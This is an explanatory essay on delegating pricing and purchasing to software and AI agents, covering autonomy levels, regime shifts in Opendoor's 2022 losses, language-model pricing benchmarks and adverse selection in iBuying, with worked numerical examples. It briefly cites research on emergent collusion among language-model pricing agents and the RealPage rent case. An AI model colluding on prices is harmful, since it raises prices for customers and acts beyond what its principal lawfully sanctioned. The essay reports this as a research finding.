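# Lessons from pricing failures for delegating economic decisions to AI agents

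## What is handed over when software sets a price

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to work out the prices at which a firm buys or sells. Airlines began to price seats this way in the 1980s, and hotels, online sellers, landlords, home buyers and stock traders have since adopted it. Most of this pricing causes no trouble, but some has failed at great expense. Those failures are relevant again now that companies are connecting language models, the text-producing AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to price lists, supplier contracts and payment cards. A language model connected this way becomes an AI agent, a system that uses an AI model to take actions such as ordering, pricing or paying over many steps without instructions for each one. Economists use the term "principal" for the person or firm that an agent acts for.

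How much the principal of a new agent can learn from an old failure depends on what the software controlled. Some programs only produced a number for a person to read, while others spent the money.

### Four parts of a pricing decision

A shop has 40 winter coats left in January. Somebody has to estimate demand, say 20 coats sold at $80 or 30 at $60. Somebody also has to choose an objective. If the aim is the highest revenue in January, $60 is the better price, because it brings in $1,800 against $1,600. If the aim is the most cash from all 40 coats, and a liquidator pays $30 for each one left over, the same demand estimate makes $80 the better price, with $2,200 against $2,100. Somebody then needs the authority to commit the shop's money, which for a seller means giving up margin and for a buyer means paying. Finally, somebody has to execute the decision by changing the right labels to the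 right figure, and only once.

Software can take over any one of these parts and leave the rest to people. Each part can also fail on its own. A shop with an accurate forecast can still set bad prices if it chose the wrong objective, and a sound price does harm if a faulty program attaches it to the wrong product or buys at that price ten thousand times.

### How software arrives at a price

The simplest pricing software is a rule-based repricer, which applies an if-then rule to data it collects. A seller of toasters might set it to charge one cent less than the cheapest rival but never less than $22. If the rival charges $25, the program sets the price at $24.99; if the rival drops to $21, it sets the price at $22. The program makes no estimates of its own, so whoever writes the rule has to guess beforehand that undercutting is profitable and that $22 covers the costs. A language model can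 also choose the complete rule, as in one variant of *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), a laboratory study in which people choose pricing rules for competing firms.

A statistical valuation model uses past sales to estimate how much each feature of an asset adds to its price. For houses, it is usually called an automated valuation model. Suppose past sales in a town fit a base price of $100,000 for the neighbourhood, plus $200 per square foot and $15,000 per bathroom. The model would then value a 1,500-square-foot house with two bathrooms at $430,000. That figure estimates the sale price, and somebody still has to turn it into an offer. An iBuyer, a company that makes quick cash offers on houses and resells them, subtracts a spread, which is the gap between what it pays and what it expects to get back. With a 6% spread, it would offer $404,200.

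Reinforcement learning dispenses with the table of past sales and learns by trial. The program tries prices, records the profit that follows and shifts towards the prices that paid. In Q-learning, a common version, it keeps a score Q for each price in each market situation and updates the score after every trial:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q available next)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. If α is 0.1, δ is 0.9, the old score for charging $2 is 10, the profit this round is 4 and the best score available next is 10, the new score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 10), or 10.3. Because one trial changes the score so little, such programs need very many trials. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites Fish and colleagues, who ran early experiments on language-model pricing, as saying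 that long training and the risk of exploitation by competitors are obstacles to practical use.

A language-model agent starts from written instructions and a briefing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of simulated markets, reproduces a complete example of both. The instructions make the model the pricing manager of "Firm A" and limit its prices to between 0.00 and 5.00. Each round, the model receives a table showing every firm's price and its own quantity and profit for the last 20 rounds, and the plan and "insight" it wrote the round before. In one insight, the model wrote that prices had been stable for five rounds and that rivals did not follow small price changes. The model then writes its next price. It has no demand equation and no training in this market, and because the provider's software draws each word partly at random, the same briefing can yield different prices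 on different runs.

That flexibility has measurable value. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that language models adapted faster than standard learning algorithms and outperformed them. Most of the advantage disappeared against "full-information" learners, which can calculate what each price they did not choose would have earned. They also found that prices depend on how the developer sets up the agent, such as whether it sees rivals' raw price history or a summary of its own profits. A firm that hands pricing to such an agent therefore still makes pricing decisions when it chooses what to tell the agent, whether or not anyone at the firm realizes it.

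### A ladder of delegation

Any of these four methods can run with a person checking every price or with nobody checking. These arrangements fall into ordered levels according to who performs each part of the decision.

| Rung | Estimate | Objective | Authority to commit money | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| Default with human approval | Software | Person | Person, who accepts or changes the proposed price | Software |
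| Automatic action within bounds | Software | Person | Software, up to a limit that a person sets | Software |
| Agent that also chooses suppliers, tools and tactics | Software | Person states a goal, software fills in the rest | Software, within whatever limits remain | Software, by means it selects |

A house-price estimate on a property website is advice. A system that fills in next month's rents and waits for a manager to approve them proposes a default. The toaster repricer with its $22 floor acts automatically within set limits. At the highest level of delegation, the software also starts to determine the objective. A principal who writes "run the shop at a profit" has not said whether a discount for a regular customer is good business, so the agent has to decide.

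Engineers have long drawn up scales like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the levels of driving automation for cars are similar. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the fullest treatment for AI agents, defining five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In its running example, the model, tools, computer and research request stay the same, and only how often the user must step in changes. At the lowest level, the agent suggests search terms while the user plans. At the third, the agent drafts the plan and carries it out, and the user can comment or pause it but cannot take over.

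The exercise shows that capability and autonomy are separate. Capability is how well a system predicts, reasons and carries out a task. Autonomy is the range, size and speed of the actions it may take without a person's approval. The toaster repricer has almost no capability, yet its owner may let it change thousands of prices overnight. A very accurate valuation model has no autonomy if its only output is a figure in an appraiser's report. Better training makes a system more capable, but somebody has to decide to give it more autonomy. Feng and colleagues argue that developers should make that design choice deliberately rather than assume that autonomy comes with a better model.

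Definitions of autonomy differ. Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" only for freedom from the user's involvement and "agency" for the capacity to act, which grows with the tools an agent can reach. A program that runs a calculator all day unsupervised has much autonomy but little agency. It makes sense to count both as autonomy where money is at stake, since a free choice of suppliers can expose the principal to loss just as a higher spending limit can. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, lists another approach that grades autonomy by task performance. Grading it this way would bring capability back into the definition and hide the case that matters most here, a weak system with wide permissions.

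### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Firms have routinely used rules and statistical models to set prices for decades, but there is little public evidence of firms letting a language model post live prices without review. The 2026 research on language models in pricing relies largely on simulated markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes them as plausible candidates for real-world pricing, which is a claim about what firms could do. Cost is unlikely to stop firms, since the agents in *Who Leads and Who Collects* ran on the cheapest models that four providers offered in September 2026.

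Procurement has gone further. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting contracts are binding, but gives no volumes. According to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), the negotiation company Pactum claims that Walmart used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers, while some competing vendors are still at an early stage with American retailers. Unaudited figures from the software-buying platform Vertice (2026) show its agent handling more than 4,000 live negotiations over $500 million of spending, roughly $125,000 each, with an average saving of 18%. Vertice says that customers can review every round or let the agent negotiate from start to finish, with no ceiling on contract value. Together,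 these accounts suggest that a few very large buyers use AI negotiators routinely, mostly for repetitive contracts, and that use elsewhere is closer to trials.

Consumer shopping attracts the most publicity but has the least volume. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) announced a way for agents to pay by card, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan and with a security check on every purchase. Human approval is therefore the default, though The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that buying within preset limits is expected later. Walmart went further with its "Agent Profiles", announced in October, which let a customer either approve each purchase or allow an agent to buy alone up to a cap such as $50, $100 or $200 (The Straits Times, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*). Amazon has blocked outside agents,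 including Meta's Muse. Gap and Coach let agents browse but not check out, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox*. What an agent may do therefore depends on the seller as well as on the agent's principal.

Estimates of the volume vary widely because they measure different degrees of delegation. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports a prediction by the software company Salesforce that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in worldwide online sales during the week of Black Friday. "Influence" includes every shopper who asked a chatbot for gift ideas and then paid in the ordinary way. For purchases that an agent completes entirely, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) gives a forecast by the research firm eMarketer of $1.44 billion in the United States for the whole of 2026. That is about 0.14% of the more than $1 trillion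 that American retailers expected to take over the holiday season alone. Growth is fast, however. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that the fraud-prevention company counted 197 times as many agent orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, though the base was small and the count covers only Forter's own network.

Shoppers have reasons to be wary of letting AI agents buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. According to NDTV Profit, in more than half of the failures the agent bought something that did not meet the stated requirements, which means that over a fifth of all trips ended in a wrong purchase. In a survey by the identity-software company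 Okta, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent buy without review. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* puts the share who would let an agent buy on its own at 6%. The wording of the question evidently matters, but on either figure most people want to review a purchase before an agent makes it.

### Which failures become public

Most of the evidence on what happens when delegation goes wrong comes from six cases. In 2021 the American property site Zillow decided to close its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, after overpaying for houses. In 2012 faulty trading software brought the stockbroker Knight Capital close to collapse in under an hour. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated selling helped drive American share prices down steeply, and most of the loss reversed within the hour. In 2011 the repricing rules of two Amazon booksellers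 reacted to each other until a biology text was priced in the millions of dollars. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, claiming that its product helped landlords align their rents. In 2025 Anthropic ran Project Vend with the testing company Andon Labs, in which a language model chose the stock, suppliers and prices of a small office shop and lost money.

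These cases are a biased sample because some pricing failures are more likely to become public than others. Zillow and Knight were publicly traded and had to disclose large losses, whereas a private firm that mispriced its goods for a year could absorb the loss without disclosing it. Overpaying is also easier to detect than undercharging. A buyer that overpays discovers the loss on resale, but a seller that charges too little sees strong sales and may never find out. Vendors, in contrast, publicize successes, and the sample negotiations in Vertice's announcement all went well for the customer.

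The cases cannot yield a failure rate because nobody has published the number of deployments. Ten public disasters could be ten failures among a hundred deployments or among a hundred thousand. Visa's test does have a known total, 330 trips, but it covers three products and does not measure the size of losses in a business. A well-documented failure can show that a particular mechanism exists and, where investigators obtained the firm's records, whether the fault lay in the estimate, the objective, the authority or the execution.

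## Regime shifts: when past prices stop predicting

A price estimate can go wrong even when the software hasn't changed, because statistical pricing relies on past sales and works only as long as new sales resemble them. Statisticians call a market stationary if the probabilities behind its data stay the same over time, and nonstationary if they change. A regime shift is a change in how a market works that makes relationships learned from past data wrong.

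### Three ways for a market to change

A pricing model predicts a price Y from facts X, such as a house's size and location. In a covariate shift, only the facts change. For example, a model trained mostly on suburban houses may start receiving city flats, whose prices it has rarely seen, although such flats sell for what they always did. In a concept shift, the relation between X and Y changes, so the same house sells for less than it would have in spring because buyers now pay more for their mortgages.

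Third, the pricing policy itself may change how people behave. Suppose a shop buys kettles for $20 each and sells 100 a week at $40. When it cut the price to $30 for a week without warning, it sold 300. Its software projects that three ordinary weeks and one discount week will bring in a monthly profit of $9,000, against $8,000 with no discounts, so the shop makes the monthly discount a rule. Customers notice, and half of those who used to buy in ordinary weeks now wait for the sale. The shop sells 150 kettles a month at $40 and 450 at $30, for a profit of $7,500, which is less than it would have made with no discounts.

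The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, now called the Lucas critique, about government policy in 1976. People act on the policy they expect, so relations estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another. In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (2020) called predictions "performative" when they change the outcome they are meant to predict, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers down another road. Performative effects can alter the inputs, the relation between inputs and outcome, or both, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains, so they are distinguished from other shifts by their cause, the prediction itself.

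Firms usually check a pricing rule with a backtest, which runs the rule over past data and adds up what it would have earned. With input drift, the past data contains too few of the new cases to affect the score much. With a concept shift, the backtest scores the rule against the old relation, unless the data includes a similar shift. A longer history can help with both, but it does not help the kettle shop, because no customer in the old data had yet learned to expect a monthly sale. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a firm that wants to foresee such reactions also needs a record of what its model predicted at the time.

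Retraining on fresh data is the usual remedy, but it can repeat the problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the data as dependent on the model a firm uses. When the firm retrains on those data and uses the new model, the data change and the model is out of date again. Lee and Zrnic (2026) add in *Partially Performative Prediction* that real shifts usually combine the model's own effect with outside change. A firm whose errors are growing may therefore be unable to tell how much of the growth its model caused.

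### How holding time multiplies the error

A shop that misjudges demand can change the label tomorrow. A house buyer has to live with the forecast until the house sells.

Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 today. An iBuyer expects prices to rise 1% a month and plans to resell in four months, so it forecasts a resale price of 400,000 × 1.01⁴, or about $416,200. It pays $395,400, leaving a spread of 5% below the forecast. Prices instead fall 1% a month, and the house sells for 400,000 × 0.99⁴, or about $384,200. The gap between forecast and outcome is 8% of the starting price, which exceeds the spread and leaves a loss of $11,200 before repairs, interest and selling costs.

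The monthly forecast is wrong by two percentage points whatever the holding time, but the result depends heavily on how long the buyer holds:

| Months held | Forecast resale | Price paid | Actual resale | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $404,000 | $383,800 | $396,000 | +$12,200 |
| 2 | $408,000 | $387,600 | $392,000 | +$4,400 |
| 4 | $416,200 | $395,400 | $384,200 | −$11,200 |
| 6 | $424,600 | $403,400 | $376,600 | −$26,800 |

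The gap is roughly the monthly error times the number of months until the house sells. A 5% spread covers this error for about two and a half months. Houses also take longer to sell in a falling market, so the number of months tends to grow along with the monthly error.

### Opendoor in 2022

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, began 2022 with its first profitable quarter, earning $28 million according to Inman (2022). It then bought more than 14,000 houses in the second quarter. Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve raised its target interest rate by three percentage points in under five months, and mortgage rates nearly doubled from a year earlier. Opendoor's *Letter to Shareholders 4Q22* reports the effect on prices in the company's markets, which went from rising 3% a month in early May to falling 1% a month by mid-July. These figures aren't seasonally adjusted, so part of the change is the slowdown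 that follows most springs.

The individual valuations seem to have held up. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Opendoor CEO Eric Wu About Building a Marketplace*, Wu said that the company had become very good at judging what a house was worth on the day, down to the slope of the yard, and had misjudged the slope of the market. Nothing like the turn had appeared in its backtests, even in data from the 2008 financial crisis. He also said that some of its models had shown such a fall to be possible, and that the company had not thought it likely. So the failure was partly one of human judgment about how much weight to give a bad scenario. (Zillow had also blamed forecasting when it left the business a year earlier.)

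Opendoor's losses took months to appear. In August, it resold 42% of its houses for less than it had paid, and 76% in Phoenix, according to YipitData figures quoted in Calculated Risk's *Bloomberg* (2022). These figures exclude the fees sellers paid Opendoor and the cost of repairs and marketing. For the third quarter, Opendoor (2022) reported a net loss of $928 million, of which $573 million was an inventory adjustment. Accounting rules require a firm to write down each house it expects to sell below cost, but do not let it count expected gains on the others. Most of the quarter's net loss was therefore a forecast of future losses. On the 8,520 houses it sold that quarter, Opendoor lost $22 million after repair, holding and selling costs, or about $3,000 each. In the fourth quarter, the average loss reached $28,000 a house, according to Walter-Warner's *Opendoor loses $400M as home sales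 tank*.

The company's net loss for the year was $1.4 billion, but the regime shift cost it less than that, since it had also lost $662 million in 2021, while prices were rising. A better measure is the margin on the houses it made offers on between March and June 2022. By the end of the year it had sold, or agreed to sell, two-thirds of them at a combined margin of −3.8%, against a usual target of 4% to 6%. That shortfall of 8 to 10 percentage points is close to the gap in the worked example, and the unsold third may well have done worse.

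### Would any dealer have lost?

Opendoor argued that this was a once-in-forty-years event and that anyone holding thousands of houses on borrowed money would have suffered. Its balance sheet supports the point about borrowing. At the end of September the company held $6.1 billion of houses against $1.5 billion of shareholders' equity, so each 1% fall in house prices cost it about 4% of its equity. A dealer who valued every house by hand but borrowed as much would have had the same exposure. Offerpad, a smaller rival, lost $80 million in the same quarter after three profitable ones, but it is also an iBuyer, so its loss doesn't show how a company without a pricing algorithm would have done. A fair comparison would need conventional house flippers who bought in the same cities in the same months.

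Houses that Opendoor made offers on after the market turned, at wider spreads, earned a margin of 9.7% in the fourth quarter, while those from earlier offers lost 8.9%. The 9.7% overstates the newer group's performance because the easiest houses sell first. Opendoor expected the full group to end up at 4% to 6%. Even so, the company could price houses at a profit once it had updated its view of the market and charged for the risk.

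The reply is therefore convincing about why each house lost money, but less convincing about why there were so many of them. Software that quotes a price within minutes removes the slow human appraisal that would otherwise limit purchases. A person who buys ten houses a quarter and fails to notice that the market has turned loses money on ten houses. Opendoor's management chose the volume and the debt, but automated valuation made the volume practical.

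### Noticing the change, and acting on it

A company can check its forecasts by comparing predicted prices with actual ones as sales come in, but if it holds a house for four months, the first full test of May's forecast arrives in September. Random errors also make small shifts hard to detect. If valuations typically miss by 7% in a calm market, the average error over n sales has a standard error of 7%/√n, so it takes about 196 sales to distinguish a 1% shift from chance at two standard errors. Opendoor sold that many homes nationally in a little over two days in the third quarter, but with some 50 markets, it would have needed more than three months to sell that many in an average city.

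On Opendoor's *OPEN Q3 2022 Earnings Call*, its chief investment officer, Daniel Morillo, described watching mortgage applications, views of listings, visits and offers in close to real time. These signals are weaker than sale prices, but they show buyers withdrawing before any sale price falls. Somebody has to decide how large a drop in visits justifies offering less for homes, and a false alarm means missing good purchases.

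Once a firm believes the signal, it can shorten its horizon by reselling houses sooner. Opendoor cut its average repair time from 23 days to 15. At the worked example's error of two percentage points a month, saving eight days reduces the error by about half a percent of a house's price, which is small compared with an 8% gap. Selling faster usually means cutting the price, and Opendoor admits that it did not cut list prices "quickly or aggressively enough". By December, 55% of its houses had been on the market for more than 120 days, compared with 33% of comparable listings.

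Wider spreads protect only new purchases, not contracts already signed. Opendoor widened its spreads substantially in the second quarter, but about a third of the $573 million write-down came from houses that it had agreed to buy, did not yet own, and later bought. At the end of the year, houses from before the market turned still made up nearly four-fifths of its inventory by value. The wider spreads also drove sellers away. Only 10% to 15% of serious sellers accepted an offer, down from more than 30% in the past.

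Buying fewer houses takes effect with the same delay. New purchase contracts fell 73% in the third quarter, while completed purchases fell only 41%, to 8,380 houses. Fewer houses also bring in less revenue to cover staff and software, which added to the year's loss. A firm can stop buying altogether, just as price halts stop trading on stock exchanges, but it still owns the houses it has already bought.

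### Do language-model agents notice?

A language model reads its current situation at every step, which should help when conditions change. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) tests this in a simulated market where participants trade electricity with each other. Its language-model bidders did about as well as epsilon-greedy, a simple learning program that mostly repeats whatever has worked best and occasionally tries something at random. After the researchers changed the market, the language models' results stayed largely the same and the learning program's fell substantially. A firm would normally let such a program keep learning, but the researchers allowed no further training after the change, so the program had to rely on what it had learned in the old market while the language models could read about the new one.

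*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far, and its results are less reassuring. The test uses Bazaar, a simulated market built at the payments company Visa. In each round, a language model competes with three rule-based sellers by offering a product configuration and a price to each of 24 customers. The model is never shown what the customers value, only which offer won and at what price. Nothing changes for the first 30 rounds. Then, at some point between rounds 31 and 40, twelve of the customers swap their preferences for two product features, unannounced. The other twelve serve as controls. Most models played the full game ten times.

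The researchers compared each model's share of wins among the customers who changed, just before the swap and 30 to 39 rounds after it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 3.3 percentage points above its earlier peak. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which earned the highest total profit, ended 11.9 points below its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell the most, by 19.2 points each. These two had improved fastest before the swap, so a test in a stable market would have ranked them as the quickest learners.

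The models' written notes suggest why. The models recorded the unexpected losses within a few rounds, so they had detected a problem. Those that failed to recover then settled on one new theory of what the customer wanted and kept adjusting within it. Opus 4.6 kept a list of configurations and prices for each customer under a heading with the instruction to change nothing. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is revision rather than detection. Opendoor similarly saw the market turning in the second quarter but cut its list prices too slowly.

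Older methods adapted more slowly but more consistently than language models. Thompson sampling, a standard statistical technique that tries each option in proportion to its chance of being the best, took about 30 rounds to return to its earlier win rate. The best language models took five to ten, and the worst never recovered. These results come from tests with synthetic customers and a single abrupt swap that left total demand unchanged. The models held no stock, so a mistake reduced only that round's sales. If an agent buys inventory, its mistakes would also affect later results, as Opendoor's did.

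Better models may help, but the evidence is mixed. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard et al., 2025) gave models 100 periods to find profitable prices while demand moved in a regular pattern, and newer models generally scored higher. But a regular pattern is easier to learn than a sudden break. In Bazaar, at default settings, Claude Opus 4.7 captured 10% of the profit available with hindsight, while the older Opus 4.6 captured 29.5%.

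Financial trading has produced many more agents, but they have been tested less well. The survey *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that most evaluations cover six to twelve months of a single market regime. TradingAgents had a reported Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) of between 5.60 and 8.21. These exceptionally high figures come from three months in early 2024, when the shares it traded, Apple, Google and Amazon, were rallying. FinMem's reported 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss in a controlled re-evaluation. Among the systems surveyed, the best evidence across regimes comes from HedgeAgents, which was tested from 2021 to 2023.

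Backtests have an extra weakness when the trader is a language model, because its training text may include news from after the test dates. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gives this leakage as a reason to test on live markets, where the outcomes cannot be in the training text. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran such a live test on shares and cryptocurrencies. Results depended less on the underlying model than on the framework, the software that determines what information the agent receives and how it reaches a trade. A firm that replaces the model but keeps the framework may therefore see little change in how its agent behaves when market conditions change.

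## Adverse selection and the winner's curse

A pricing model can lose money even in a market that never changes, because homeowners choose which of its offers to accept. If they know things about their houses that are missing from the model's data, they accept mainly the offers that are too high. Economists call this adverse selection. The winner's curse is a related problem in auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, the winner tends to be the one who overestimated it most.

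### Used cars and oil leases

The economist George Akerlof explained adverse selection in 1970 with the market for used cars. Suppose the cars in a town are worth anything from $0 to $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owners know which cars are good, so buyers have to offer one price for all cars. At $10,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to a buyer, so buyers lose an average of $2,500 per car. If buyers cut the price to $7,500, owners who value their cars above that drop out, and the average value to a buyer falls to $5,625. Buyers would also lose money at every lower price, so nobody trades.

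In *Flip Flop*, Kiger (2021) quotes Stanford finance professor Amit Seru applying this to iBuyers. An algorithm that quickly values houses offers roughly an average price for houses that look alike in the data. Owners of the better houses think the offer is too low, while owners of the flawed ones are delighted with it.

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described the winner's curse in 1971, when they tried to explain poor returns on offshore drilling leases. A lease sale is close to a common-value auction, in which the prize is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much. Suppose each bidder's estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and each bids $20,000 below its estimate. With two bidders, the higher estimate is about $11,300 too high on average, so the winner makes about $8,700. With five bidders, the highest estimate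 is about $23,300 too high, and the winner loses about $3,300. With ten, the loss is about $10,800.

Adverse selection happens when the seller knows something the buyer doesn't, so it can hurt a buyer who has no competitors. The winner's curse comes from competition among bidders and can occur even if the seller has no private knowledge. For example, a government that auctions a stretch of seabed may know less about the oil than any of the bidders. When an owner who knows a house well collects offers from two iBuyers, the iBuyers face both problems.

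### Why an unbiased model overpays

Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and its owner knows it. An iBuyer's estimate is $400,000 plus an error e, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The iBuyer offers its estimate minus a spread s. The owner accepts any offer that is at most k below the true value, where k is what a quick sale is worth to them. Then:

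offer = 400,000 + e − s

the owner accepts if e ≥ s − k

average margin = s − E[e | e ≥ s − k]

The last term is the average error among accepted offers. With a spread of $20,000 and a k of $12,000, the owner accepts only if the estimate is at least $8,000 too high. If σ is $20,000, this happens 34% of the time. The iBuyer's errors average zero over all the houses it values, but about $21,400 over the houses it buys. That is more than the spread, so the iBuyer loses about $1,400 per purchase before repairs and other costs. Testing the model's accuracy on all houses would not reveal this problem.

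The table shows the share of owners who accept and the average gain or loss per house for other spreads and error sizes, with k still at $12,000.

| σ | Spread of $10,000 | Spread of $20,000 | Spread of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 58%, +$3,200 | 21%, +$6,300 | 4%, +$8,000 |
| $20,000 | 54%, −$4,700 | 34%, −$1,400 | 18%, +$1,100 |
| $40,000 | 52%, −$20,700 | 42%, −$17,200 | 33%, −$14,200 |

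Better accuracy raises the margin far more than a wider spread does. In the case that loses $1,400, an extra $1,000 of spread adds only about $285 to the margin, because it drives away the owners whose houses the iBuyer had overvalued least. Halving σ adds about $7,700. To match that gain with the spread alone, the iBuyer would have to widen it to $72,000, and only about one owner in 740 would accept. No spread can earn more than $12,000 a house, since no owner in the example sells for less than $388,000.

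If a second iBuyer uses the same spread and makes independent errors of the same size, and the owner takes the higher offer, the average loss on a purchase grows from $1,400 to about $2,600.

The example assumes that every owner knows the exact value of their house and is equally eager to sell quickly. Real owners vary, and the iBuyer stays in business because some are in a greater hurry. An owner who would give up $30,000 for a quick sale accepts many offers based on estimates that are about right or even too low. With the same spread and a σ of $20,000, the iBuyer makes about $9,800 on each house it buys from such owners.

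### Which houses iBuyers avoid

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, looked for adverse selection in property records and listings from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The data include about 6,000 purchases by the iBuyers Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin, and more than 885,000 sales that involved no iBuyer.

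The iBuyers resold houses for about 5% more than they had paid. This gross spread excludes their costs and the service fee of 6.5% to 7.5% they charged sellers. Most of the spread came from buying cheaply. They paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar houses in the same zip code and quarter, or about $9,000 less on an average house, and they sold for 1.6% more than other sellers did.

Buchak and colleagues then tested how well recorded facts, such as a house's size, age and heating, explain its price. Allowing for zip code and quarter, these facts explained over 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved and 68% when none was. They conclude that other buyers use information the algorithms lack, such as the view or the state of the house next door. The owner probably has that information too. However, recorded facts also explained iBuyers' resale prices better, even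 though many of those buyers could have looked at the view. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from iBuyers choosing standard houses.

That choice is evidence that the iBuyers feared adverse selection. To find which houses were hard to price, the researchers fitted a pricing model to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, and noted where it made its largest errors. The iBuyers later bought nothing in the hardest-to-price quarter of the market, even in places where they were active. They also avoided houses with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. Among the houses they bought, those that were hardest to price earned them the least.

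The worked example shows why a buyer might make no offer on such a house rather than a low one. With a σ of $40,000, the iBuyer would need a spread of about $123,000 to break even, and about one owner in 360 would accept its offer.

Property records can't show what would happen if iBuyers knew less, so Buchak and colleagues built a simulated market calibrated to 2018 data. Some houses in it have a hidden fault that the owner knows about, and the iBuyer receives a signal of the fault that is nearly always right. Half the sellers are in a hurry. iBuyers handle about 5% of sales with this signal, and just above 1% when the signal is worthless.

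Careful but slow inspection doesn't solve the problem. If an iBuyer takes 25 days to close a purchase instead of the usual 15, its market share falls below 1%, because its main customers were sellers in a hurry. In a hot market, where ordinary listings sell in about a month, its share drops close to zero. Roughly 80% of the houses it buys there after a good signal about their quality are faulty, because owners of sound houses can sell quickly without a discount.

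According to Buchak and colleagues, iBuyers could handle only 20% of sales even with perfect technology. Better pricing doesn't make a house resell faster, and an empty house costs money while nobody uses it. In their simulation, an iBuyer that could rent out its houses until they sold would nearly triple its share, to 14%.

These market shares depend on the model's assumptions. The hidden fault in the model costs only $1,490 to repair, well under 1% of a typical price, so the steep drop in market share reflects thin margins more than serious defects. Tomasz Piskorski, a co-author, wrote for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value can be enough to attract owners of problem houses. The two models are too different to read much into the similar figure in the worked example, where the losing case has a standard deviation of 5%.

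### Opendoor's argument against wide spreads

By September 2025, when Kaz Nejatian became its chief executive, Opendoor had lost $3.93 billion since 2014, according to Inman's *Opendoor CEO's plan* (2025). It had also almost stopped buying houses. On Opendoor's *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Nejatian blamed the wide spreads his predecessors had used for protection. He argued that the only owners who accept a large spread are "people who know things that you don't know". Opendoor cut its spreads in October, and he said it would now profit from volume and speed instead of betting on house prices.

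The worked example partly supports this. When the spread rises from $20,000 to $30,000, the average overvaluation among accepted offers rises from $21,400 to $28,900, so the iBuyer does end up with houses worth less relative to its estimates. But its margin also rises, because the spread grows by $10,000 and the overvaluation by only $7,500. In this example, a wider spread reduces the number of houses the iBuyer buys but never the profit on each house.

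The result depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that 90 of 100 houses are sound and worth $400,000, while ten have a hidden defect and are worth $350,000. A model that can't tell them apart values each at the average, $395,000. Owners accept any offer no more than $20,000 below their house's true value. With a spread of $15,000, the offer is $380,000, all 100 owners accept, and the iBuyer makes an average of $15,000 a house. With a spread of $20,000, the offer is $375,000. The 90 owners of sound houses refuse, and the iBuyer loses $25,000 on each of the other ten. Nejatian would be right about a market like this one, where a few large defects cause most of the error. In the simulated market of Buchak and colleagues, houses are also either sound or defective, and lower offers also drive away the owners of sound houses.

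His word "only" is still too strong. The iBuyers in the property records paid less than other buyers and resold for slightly more than other sellers, without much renovation. Houses with hidden faults are unlikely to have sold at a premium. After iBuyers arrived, people who owned the kind of house they buy also became more likely to leave the area, which suggests that many sellers accepted lower prices to sell quickly. The houses Opendoor bought at wider spreads in 2022, after prices began to fall, did much better than its earlier purchases.

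Narrow spreads work if the estimates are good. In the worked example with a σ of $20,000, the most profitable spread is about $35,000, which earns about $260 per offer. With a σ of $10,000, the best spread is about $13,000 and earns about $2,000 per offer. Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025) also puts narrower spreads second, explaining that higher profit per transaction would allow the company to reduce them. If Opendoor narrowed its spreads before its estimates improved, it should expect larger losses.

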